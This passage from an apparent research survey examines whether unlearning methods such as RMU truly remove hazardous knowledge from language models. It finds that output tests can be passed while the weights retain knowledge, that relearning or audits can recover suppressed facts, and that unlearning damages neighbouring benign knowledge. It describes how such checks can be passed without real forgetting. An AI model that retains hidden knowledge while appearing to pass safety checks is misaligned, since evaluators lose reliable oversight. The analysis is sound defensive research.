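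Anyone who applies the theorems to a model must therefore specify what is uncertain, and to whom. One option is to use an outsider's beliefs, as in the examples with exam questions. The inequality then holds for any beliefs that obey the rules of probability, but the leakage depends on the person as well as the model. If a model states the answer to a four-option question, a novice who thinks all four options equally likely gains 2 bits, and an expert who already knows it gains nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*, avoid choosing a single outsider. They calculate the worst leakage to anyone whose uncertainty about the data is at least b bits, though the developer still has to choose b.

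A feature that varies across the data can also serve as the random variable. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, consider a hiring model that should not reveal an applicant's gender. With Z as the feature to hide and Y as the model's output, they minimise

(1 − λ) · (loss of utility) + λ · I(Z;Y)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much forgetting matters relative to usefulness. If Z is the entire input and the loss of utility is the error in reconstructing it, this becomes rate-distortion theory, the classical theory of lossy compression. Their method comes with a guarantee about guessing. For a feature with two equally common values, a leak of 0.1 bits limits any observer to about 68% accuracy, and a leak of 0.01 bits limits them to about 56%.

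This works for gender because gender differs between applicants, but a dangerous fact is the same in every document that states it. Xu and Strohmer also have a version for deleting training data. They toss a coin to decide whether an input comes from the retained data or from a mixture that also includes the data to be forgotten, and they require that the model's outputs contain almost no information about the result of the toss. An auditor can check this without retraining the model.

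Passing the check would not show that hazardous knowledge is gone. If the questions have four options and the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters in both pools, a model can get every hazardous question right and still choose each letter a quarter of the time in either pool. Its outputs are then independent of the coin toss, so it passes perfectly.

The third option is to treat the training data as a random sample. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) take this approach in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* to study a developer who has only the trained model and the examples to be deleted. The updated model should match one retrained without those examples.

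Their simplest learner receives points on a line, labelled 0 or 1, and stores the position of the leftmost point labelled 1. If the developer has to delete that point, the correct new answer is the next point labelled 1, which the learner never stored. Two datasets can share the first point and differ in the second, so no method could give the right answer for both. Radić and colleagues prove that the information a model Y must store about its dataset D satisfies, roughly,

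I(D;Y) ≥ (new information in each correct answer after deletion, summed over requests) − (allowance for error)

The sum counts only what earlier requests haven't revealed. For 1,000 points suitably drawn from 16,000 positions, the ordinary learner stores 4 bits about the dataset. If it has to support exact deletion of up to 100 points, it must store at least 400 bits. In another example, the coefficients from ridge regression (a form of line-fitting) are all zero, so they carry no information about the data. Exact deletion still requires about 0.2 bits per training example.

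This result shows that mutual information can yield real limits on trained models once someone specifies the source of randomness. But the mutual information here measures information about which examples were in the dataset, which has no direct connection to danger. The limit also doesn't apply to a developer who kept the training data, and Radić and colleagues leave its application to modern architectures for future work.

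Mutual information can also be defined without randomness. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a fixed text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the mutual information of two texts as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) and notes that the chain rule holds for it up to a logarithmic error, so the benign-loss inequality carries over to fixed texts with a similar error. But no program can calculate K for every text. K also ignores running time, and a short program can factor N if it runs for long enough, so the problem of computing effort remains.

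### Guarantees that protect single records

For developers who find mutual information impractical, differential privacy and certified deletion are better-established guarantees, but they are a poor fit for hazardous knowledge because they protect individual records.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1, this is about 1.11, so an outsider learns very little about whether a particular record was present. For a group of k records, the factor is e^(kε). If 100 records state the same fact, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. A differentially private model can therefore learn the fact thoroughly, and for most purposes it should, since the method is meant to let models learn what many records have in common.

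Certified deletion guarantees that the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. If the developer deletes ten of the 100 documents containing the fact, a retrained model would still learn it from the other ninety, so the altered model can retain the fact and still satisfy the guarantee exactly.

These examples are reasons not to borrow the two guarantees, but they aren't evidence against mutual information, which concerns the secret itself, however many documents contain it. Certified deletion also works better when the forget set is complete. If the developer finds all 100 documents, the resulting model leaks little beyond what the remaining text implies, as with a perfect filter.

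### Bits do not measure harm

The answer to any four-option question with equally likely options carries 2 bits of information, whether the question is about the year a virus was discovered or a step that attackers usually get wrong. Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard it is to act on a guess. An attacker who lacks 10 bits has 1,024 possibilities left. Trying them all takes 17 minutes if each test takes a second, but 85 years if each test is a month-long experiment.

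A developer can reduce this problem by defining the secret narrowly, or by counting leakage only towards impermissible answers, as Glukhov and colleagues do. The choice of measure also affects how much usefulness is lost by protecting the secret. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) measures what a release reveals about one chosen property of a dataset. In its experiments, a mechanism designed for this measure lost less usefulness than mechanisms designed for two broader measures.

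Makhdoumi and colleagues' limit on an attacker's gain gives mutual information some connection to harm, because the penalty in it can measure damage, but the guarantee is too weak to be of practical use for catastrophic harms. If the worst outcome counts as 1,000 units of harm, the developer would have to keep the leak below about 0.0000002 bits to guarantee a gain of at most 1 unit.

A related objection is that a dangerous fact adds little risk if anyone can look it up. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. If the outsider's background knowledge B already determines the secret, no release can leak anything more about it, and the unavoidable loss I(U;S|B) is also zero. A developer who assumed an outsider with no background knowledge might remove benign knowledge without improving safety.

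But public facts may be scattered across specialist papers that a novice couldn't find or understand. A chatbot that collects and explains them might save the novice years, even though the conditional mutual information is zero, just as it is when a chatbot factors a public number. Marginal risk therefore depends on usable information, and measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only books and a search engine.

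### The difficulty of estimating leakage

Even if mutual information is the right measure, it may be impossible to calculate in practice. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) calls computing it for high-dimensional variables "a notoriously hard problem". Xu and colleagues describe how two popular estimators fail. One can't give an estimate above the logarithm of the number of samples it compares at once, so with 1,024 samples its estimate is at most 10 bits, even if the true value is 1,000. The variance of the other grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. Because of such problems, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses bounds on mutual information instead of optimising it directly.

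Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictors in V are simple enough and their penalties are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. In one simulation, they needed only about 100 samples to recover the correct dependence structure among a set of variables, and rival methods based on mutual information did worse.

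Estimating leakage still requires a sample, and a developer has only one set of released weights. The developer can instead treat many test questions as the sample and estimate how much the model's responses reveal about a typical answer. *Data Checklist* warns that training may not find the best predictor in V. The developer would then underestimate the leakage, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of safety than a high estimate is of danger.

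None of this makes the inequality false, since a bound can hold even if nobody can calculate it.

### Which results carry over to language models

The benign-loss inequality still holds for language models when the probabilities describe an outsider's beliefs. It limits what a developer can keep while keeping the Shannon leakage low, though the developer may not need the leakage to be that low. Low mutual information is also still enough to protect against an outsider with no relevant background, because such an outsider can't extract more usable information than the mutual information, provided that V includes their correct starting beliefs. The factoring example shows that this protection can fail if the outsider has background knowledge that they can't fully exploit alone.

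Results about hiding a feature such as gender apply to hazardous knowledge only by analogy, because a fixed fact has no distribution across documents. Treating model-level entanglement, the overlap measured inside one network, as the mutual information I(U;S) is also only an analogy.

A minimum loss for observers with limited computing power would need a new proof. Cryptographers and quantum information theorists have already established versions of some of the rules such a proof might use. In *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies*, Avidan, Hahn and colleagues (2025) restore a form of the data-processing inequality by accounting for the size of the circuit that processes the data. If a secret is hard to guess for observers with circuits of size s + t, it stays at least as hard for observers with circuits of size s after someone processes the data with a circuit of size t. They also prove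 that an additional message of ℓ quantum bits makes the secret easier to guess by at most 2ℓ bits, again with a small adjustment to the observer's circuit size.

Other rules depend on the definition of entropy. *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy* (2017) reports that a similar limit for ordinary messages holds under one definition of computational entropy but probably fails under the standard one, and that the limit can't hold for messages that are too long. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) proves a version of Pinsker's inequality, which limits how well an observer can tell two situations apart. The proof closely follows the original.

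These results limit how much a release can help an observer. Establishing a minimum loss requires proving the reverse, that a release which keeps enough benign knowledge must also reveal something usable about the secret. The example of N shows that this can't be true in general, so the proof would have to assume that people can feasibly deduce the hazardous facts from the benign ones. If a short calculation leads from U to S, anyone who recovers all of U from the release can also recover S. The harder case is a user who recovers only part of U, which the original proof handled with the chain rule.

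## Whether the knowledge has gone or is only harder to reach

Researchers can't judge how much utility a model loses for the knowledge removed unless they know how much knowledge has actually gone. Most unlearning experiments estimate this from a test score, so they make the tradeoff look better than it is when a method only hides knowledge from the test.

### What a low score covers

On Yi-34B, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% with little harm to general knowledge. The drop looks even larger when measured in bits. If a model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, each answer gives an outsider roughly 0.80 bits of information about the correct option at a score of 75.3%, and roughly 0.01 bits at 30.7%.

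But those 0.01 bits describe only which option the model picks when someone asks in the standard format. The model computes its picks from its weights, so by the data-processing inequality the weights carry at least as much information about the correct answers, and possibly far more. The score is therefore only a lower bound on what published weights leak.

RMU's design is a reason to expect that much more than the minimum knowledge remains. It changes only three fairly early layers, so any facts stored in the later layers are still there, even though those layers now receive inputs they can't use. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks dangerous knowledge. For a model treated with RMU, a low score supports only the weaker conclusion that the knowledge no longer reaches the answers.

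Researchers call it suppression when the knowledge is only harder to reach, and removal when it has left the network itself. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression. The clearest example of suppression is the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which only redirects activations while the model runs. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, and the MMLU score by less than one point. By the usual measures, this looks like removal with little loss of general ability, but the weights are unchanged, so publishing them would leak as much hazardous knowledge as before.

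Whether suppression is enough depends on what the developer releases. For a chat service with private weights, suppression that held up under every possible question would protect as well as removal. RMU's suppression survives some changes in the question. *RA²* (2026) reports that, in a retest on Zephyr-7B, the treated model scored 27.3% on WMDP biology when asked directly and 27.7% when a harmless question came first, though this covers only two ways of asking. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further, any knowledge still in the model matters too.

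### An audit of what remains inside

Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, and the probes could not recover the unlearned knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) presents a more systematic check that compares a model's activations before and after unlearning.

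The check uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources give about a target. Unique information is available from only one of the sources, and redundant information is available from either. Synergistic information is available only from the two sources combined, as with the two bits in the XOR example. Suppose the target is two independent bits, the old activations reveal both, and the new activations reveal only the first. The first bit is then redundant, and the second is unique to the old activations.

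Goel and colleagues call the information unique to the old activations "unlearned knowledge", because the new ones have lost it. They call the redundant information "residual knowledge", because it was there before and is still there. Therefore

information in old activations = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

information in new activations = residual knowledge + information unique to the new activations

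These equations don't determine how much of the information is redundant, so the audit needs a separate definition of redundancy. Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers to predict the target, one from the old activations and one from the new, and push them to make the same predictions. Residual knowledge is the initial uncertainty about the target minus the classifiers' average penalty. This makes it a kind of usable information for an observer limited to simple classifiers.

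The target in the experiments was whether a question came from the forget set or the retain set, which carries at most 1 bit of information. The questions came from TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the training the experimenters gave it. The table gives the residual knowledge, in bits, after five unlearning methods and after retraining without the forget set.

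| Method | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, 0.41 bits corresponds to a classifier that is right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits to one that is right about 67% of the time, and 0.002 bits to one that is right about 53% of the time. The standard measure of forgetting, which compares a model's outputs with those of a retrained one, ranked the methods differently. On Gemma, NPO scored 0.73 and RMU only 0.56, although NPO left three times as much residual knowledge.

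Residual knowledge also helped predict whether supposedly removed knowledge could be recovered from a model. Its correlation with the success of recovery attempts was between 0.60 and 0.71 when the attempts used further training, and between 0.45 and 0.56 when they did not. These correlations are useful but not strong, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation. An existing test for whether a model was trained on a given text did worse in every comparison.

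The figures in bits are less reliable than the ranking. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the activations before unlearning, which is the same for every method. For Llama, the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so something in the estimation must vary between methods. The estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound. Goel and colleagues rightly say that a high value proves unlearning was incomplete, but they also suggest that a value near zero could certify success, which a lower bound can't do.

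RMU's good result needs particular care because the audit reads activations at the final layer, and RMU works by corrupting activations. The audit would hardly detect knowledge that remains unused in the weights of the later layers. Goel and colleagues leave extending the audit to weights for future work. Their finding agrees with Li and colleagues' failure to recover the knowledge with probes, but neither result shows that the weights have lost it.

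The audit would also need changing before anyone could use it on hazardous knowledge. It measures whether a model can distinguish forgotten questions from retained ones, not whether it contains the answers. When the questions are about invented authors, a retrained model can't distinguish the two sets, so the correct value is close to zero. But a model trained without any virology could still distinguish a virology question from a history question by its vocabulary, and would fail the audit despite having no hazardous knowledge.

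In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a model's activations scatter across questions about one subject, after subtracting its activations for the same questions with the names removed. In ten models, the activations clustered tightly for questions about Harry Potter but not for questions about invented authors. Across five unlearning methods, including RMU, when the activations were more scattered after unlearning, examples in the prompt tended to recover less of the knowledge (a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude). For other kinds of recovery, the relationship was sometimes reversed. A model can therefore appear to have lost the knowledge when tested with one recovery method and to have kept it when tested with another, and there may be no single measure of how much remains.

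Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal reference, a model trained from scratch without data on the subject, is too expensive to build. For hazardous biology, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come close to that ideal.

### Recovering private facts

A more direct test is to try to recover the information. This works best when the information has one definite form, as private data often do. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained DeepSeek-7B on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until it reproduced every answer, then applied five unlearning methods to one attribute for a few of them. An auditor who had full access to the model and knew the questions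 and the format of the answers then tried to recover the missing values.

After unlearning with one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. The auditor still recovered 97% of the characters in the postcodes. Hu and colleagues describe this as 97% of the postcodes, but their score counts matching characters. The forget set contained the postcodes of only five people, though random guessing would get only about 7% of the characters right. A model retrained without the forgotten facts stayed near chance under the same audit, so the recovered characters must have come from the unlearned model's weights and not from the auditor's knowledge of the format.

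Another method trained the model to say that it didn't know. For birth years, its forgetting score fell from 0.82 to 0.03 under the audit, so the auditor recovered nearly everything. NPO held up better, but a wider search still produced postcodes closer to the truth than random guesses. Results were similar on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Hu and colleagues think that training a model away from an answer tends to displace the answer instead of erasing it. Compressing a model can also undo unlearning, although the size of the effect varies widely. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an earlier report of up to 83% recovery, while the largest rise in its own WMDP tests was 13 percentage points.

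Some settings did resist the audit, but they usually damaged the model, and in a few cases made it useless. The privacy-utility tradeoff does not explain this damage. Hu and colleagues drew the private values at random, so one person's postcode carries no information about anything else. I(U;S) is therefore zero, and the theorems imply no loss of utility. A model retrained without those facts should be no worse at the rest, so the damage must come from the unlearning methods and the way the network stores what it learns.

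The 97% figure can't be assumed to hold for virology. Hu and colleagues did not test RMU, and they stress that private facts are largely separate from one another, while general knowledge is entangled. Someone trying to recover a dangerous skill may also not know what a correct answer looks like, whereas a postcode is six characters in a known pattern. But in virology too, a model could score perfectly on a forgetting test and still retain almost all of the knowledge.

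### Whether any output test could settle it

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of outputs, however good its questions, can prove that a trained network has forgotten. To show this, they take any unlearned model and add the original model's internal features beside its own just before the final step, where the network multiplies its features by weights to produce an output. The added features all get a weight of zero, so the outputs are unchanged for every possible input, but anyone who inspects the model's internals will find the original features intact. A score that depends only on outputs must therefore rate the models with and without the added features equally, even if the knowledge is entirely gone from the one without them.

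The proof is valid if, as it assumes, the model has room for the extra features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that without such padding, an auditor can sometimes rely on outputs alone. If the auditor already knows the features and only the final weights are in doubt, the outputs on enough different inputs determine those weights exactly. A large language model is much more complex than that case. It also doesn't need padding for knowledge to remain in it, since the knowledge was there before unlearning began and may never have been removed.

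A good output score cannot prove that a model has forgotten something, but it could still be decent evidence if ordinary methods seldom left knowledge behind. The padded model doesn't settle this, because nobody would build one by accident. To test it, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small image classifiers forget the digit 3. Almost every method cut accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, including one that only deleted the output for "3" and left every internal layer unchanged. When the team compared the internal layers with those of five retrained models, no approximate method matched on every measure. Some had kept more about the digit than retraining would, and others had erased more. The output score was therefore poor evidence of forgetting in these classifiers, though the study tested no language models.

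In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) had earlier proved a similar result and found a similar gap. After SCRUB, an image classifier never recognised the forgotten class and kept 99% accuracy on the others. On a scale where 1 means identical, its internal representations of the forgotten images had a similarity of 0.52 to those of retrained models. The original model, before unlearning, scored 0.58, and a separately retrained model scored 0.80. Low similarity can also mean that the classifier is damaged rather than hiding knowledge, as with another method that wrecked it and scored 0.02.

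The padding argument applies to models with published weights and to services that let customers retrain a model. It does not apply when a company releases only answers, because two models with identical outputs leak the same amount to someone who sees nothing else.

It also threatens internal tests, because someone who can attach features that no output reveals can also scramble those features so that a given set of probes can't read them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that their own layer-by-layer comparison is a diagnostic and can't certify deletion, and they conclude that proof has to come from how a model was computed. For simple models whose weights can be computed with exact formulas, they can delete a record and get the same model that retraining would give, which they confirmed in 2,400 deletion requests. For language models, the nearest equivalent is data filtering. If the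 training text contains no more about the secret than benign facts imply, the weights can't contain more either, so there is no need to probe them.

### The tradeoff with hidden knowledge counted

The amount of hazardous knowledge that counts as removed can depend greatly on whether we measure only what direct questions reveal or also what remains in the weights. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model holds 1,000 bits of benign knowledge and 100 bits of hazardous knowledge, and that the benign knowledge reveals 30 bits about the hazardous. An unlearning method destroys 10 bits of benign knowledge. Afterward, direct questions about the hazardous subject yield only 2 bits, but the weights still hold another 60.

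| Model | Leakage | Benign loss | Least possible loss at that leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearned, counting direct questions only | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Unlearned, counting the weights | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| Perfectly filtered | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Direct questions underestimate how much the method leaks. They put the leakage at 2 bits, for which the benign-loss inequality requires a loss of at least 28 bits, but the model has lost only 10 bits of benign knowledge. No method can violate the inequality, so the leakage figure must be wrong. A model with so small a loss must leak at least 20 bits about the secret through its benign knowledge alone, however it answers direct questions. Counting the residual knowledge raises the leakage to 62 bits. The filtered model leaks less than half as much and loses no benign knowledge.

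Nobody can draw this table for a real model because nobody has measured the overlap or the contents of the weights in bits. A small loss of usefulness therefore does not prove that the model has hidden knowledge, because the overlap may be small.

The best evidence on whether RMU removes knowledge from the weights comes from relearning. The text used for retraining also supplies knowledge, so fast relearning means little without a comparison. Shilov and colleagues found that relearning biology took six or seven times as much text after filtering or gradient masking as after RMU, so much of what RMU seemed to remove was probably still in the network. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work in which targeted retraining often restored hazardous knowledge.

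RMU can stop a model from answering direct questions about hazardous topics with a small average loss of general knowledge, but the broader claim that it removes the hazardous knowledge with almost no loss elsewhere doesn't hold. It is worth using in a chat service whose weights stay private, provided that the developer keeps testing whether new ways of asking get past it. It offers much less protection once the weights are public.

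The claims for filtering are stronger, because the model never trains on the text that the filter removes, though it can still learn from anything the filter misses. Gradient masking has a weaker guarantee, because the model does train on the unwanted text and may store some of what it learns outside the parameters that the developer deletes. The claim that gradient masking removes the knowledge therefore depends on the relearning results.

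## Whose usefulness is counted

Researchers can agree on how much hazardous knowledge a method removes and still disagree about how much usefulness the model loses, because that depends on whose questions they ask. Suppose one specialism makes up 1% of a broad test, and a model's score on those questions drops from 80% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The overall score falls by 0.01 × 55 = 0.55 points, the same as if every subject had lost 0.55 points. Hardly anyone would notice a loss spread that evenly, but here the specialists can no longer rely on the model for their work.

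The theory has the same ambiguity. The benign-loss inequality sets a minimum loss in bits, and adding unrelated knowledge to U makes that minimum a smaller share of the total. In the earlier example, the model lost 1,000 bits, or 0.1% of its benign biology. For a virologist whose work uses 5,000 bits, including all the lost ones, the same loss is 20% of the knowledge they use.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such concentrated losses in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the biology forget set, and discarded any question that the forget set could help to answer. This left 105 questions. Another language model graded the original and RMU models' answers from 1 to 10. RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about a point, but the average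 grade on these questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5. Almost 46% of the RMU model's answers, but none of the original model's, got a grade of 1, which usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7%, but they measured it on questions they had selected because the treated model failed on them. The figure shows that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

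The lost knowledge was hard to restore selectively. In a model treated with a different method, further training on the failed questions raised the average grade on neighbouring questions from 3.5 to above 7, but the model also resumed giving harmful responses to between 10% and 90% of the forget prompts, depending on the training objective. Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again kept harmful responses at zero, but the average grade went from 6.1 to 2.4 to 4.7 over three rounds as new gaps appeared in the model's knowledge.

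### Tests in which the two kinds of knowledge overlap

Several newer benchmarks deliberately include overlap between the forget and retain material. DUSK, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve of its own. The task is to remove one document, so a perfect method would make the model forget that document's own twelve professors but keep the sixty whom the other four documents also describe.

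The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns show how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last shows the average score on six standard tests. TAU uses gradient ascent and also subtracts the weight changes that training on the document produces.

| Model | Facts to forget | Shared facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 40.6 |
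| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 39.1 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 39.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 37.5 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 |

Across the nine variants that Jeung and colleagues tested, the score on shared facts was 25% to 66% below the retrained model's, while general ability was only 1% to 12% below. Some damage was built into the experiment, because they ran each method until the model's score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. But that rule doesn't explain why eight of the nine variants did proportionally more damage to the shared facts than to those other retained facts. Retraining keeps the shared facts almost perfectly, so this loss is avoidable.

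A single request can also mix the two kinds of knowledge. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) joined a question about the forgotten subject to an unrelated harmless one and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question survived. With WMDP material and five unlearning methods, between 19% and 33% survived when they asked the harmless question alone, and between 3% and 10% when they asked both together. They don't report how much the original model's answer changes when it gets both questions, so some of the drop may not be caused by unlearning.

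In another test, which is easier to interpret, they replaced wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with terms from the forget set, so that an algebra question might offer the name of a viral enzyme as an answer. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy changed by less than two points for models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, so the altered questions were probably no harder in themselves. Answering an algebra question reveals nothing about viruses, so this is a clear case of model-level entanglement, and it harms a user who has no connection with biology.

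In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) present a benchmark of 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Each pair has a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. They trained models on both and then tried to make the models unlearn the harmful use. A language model scored the helpfulness of the benign-use answers and the harmfulness of the harmful-use answers from 0 to 1, and the difference between these scores is the separation. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

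| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model harmless mostly by making it useless. The model in the last row does better on both counts than any unlearned model, so the losses in the rows above aren't inherent to the concepts. The comparison favors that model, though, because it never learned the harmful answers. The harmful answers also came from an older model than the benign ones, so differences in style may have helped the models tell them apart. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism,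 where a benign twin may be much harder to write.

RMU worked better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter version. But the concepts that suffered most differed from model to model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. A developer therefore can't use results from someone else's model to predict which of its own users will find their model less useful.

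Researchers might be able to predict the damage instead. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made two models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one set at a time, and measured the effect on passages from ten subjects. Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They also used multiple-choice questions to check one combination of unlearning method and model, gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B.

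| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The damage shrank as questions moved further from the subject of the forget set, but people asking about unrelated subjects still lost nearly as much accuracy as people asking about that subject. Gradient ascent, the crudest of the three methods, did nothing to protect retained text. The other two methods raised perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65% on average.

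Su and colleagues then trained a predictor to estimate the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. The best single clue was how far apart the forget and test passages were in meaning. It is unclear how well the predictor works, because they report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.54 to 0.59 in one comparison and as high as 0.93 elsewhere, for what seems to be the same procedure. Even at the lower correlations, the predictor would help a developer decide which neighbouring subjects to test first.

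### A method designed to spare neighbouring knowledge

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to rule out damage to neighbouring tasks by geometry. The method runs the benign requests from ConceptGuard through a model and records the activations that enter certain late layers. It finds a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix V, that together hold 95% of the activations' squared length. It then filters every change ΔW to a layer's weights W:

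new weights = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

If an activation h lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h is zero and the layer's output for h is unchanged. The protected directions took up about 8% of the dimensions in the chosen layers, which left the rest available for unlearning. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%, or benign requests unlike the ones used to find V.

The paper motivates the method by the severe damage that techniques such as RMU and NPO do to benign neighbours, but Ronchetti ran neither technique. The experiments therefore don't measure that damage or estimate how much of it the new method avoids. The only control was the same kind of training without the filter, run on a single model, and it lost no benign performance either.

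This is because benign performance is measured as the share of 519 benign requests that the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answers are right. All four models scored above 99% before and after unlearning. One of them, Granite 4.2 3B, still answered 99.8% after its MMLU score had fallen from 52.4% to 32.3%.

Granite was also the only model in which this version of the method removed much knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Its WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%. Qwen3.5 4B kept nearly all its general ability and answered far fewer harmful requests (3.9%, down from 22.5%), but its WMDP score fell by barely a percentage point. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing. The idea may still prove useful, but the results so far don't show that it can remove hazardous knowledge and leave neighbouring knowledge intact.

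### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models make it easier to see who bears the loss. They train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot trains on sentences. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps them design medicines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The developers of one model, ESM3-open, left many viral proteins out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) cites earlier work which found that the model's predictions of mutation effects became much worse for viral proteins and hardly changed for others.

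Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on full and filtered data. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, and the third removed proteins from all viruses. The broadest also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the entries. For the largest model, they used only the two broadest filters.

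Filtering worsened predictions almost entirely for viral proteins. Without a filter, growing the model from the smallest size to the largest raised the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.196 for viral proteins. With all viral proteins filtered out, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, the correlation rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter harmed viral sequence prediction about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest, while sequence prediction for other proteins stayed practically the same.

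Averages can also mislead about the removed knowledge. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, among families with enough test data. It was also the only family with a statistically clear loss in predicting mutation effects, and performance on some other families hardly changed. The average therefore makes the filter look more protective than it is for most viruses. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between models are uncertain.

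This looks like removal without any loss of utility, but only because the researchers counted everything viral as hazardous. Someone designing a vaccine needs accurate predictions about viral proteins, so the filter removes most of their reason to use the model. In the theory's terms, the vaccine designer's U overlaps heavily with S, while a plant enzyme researcher's U hardly overlaps with it.

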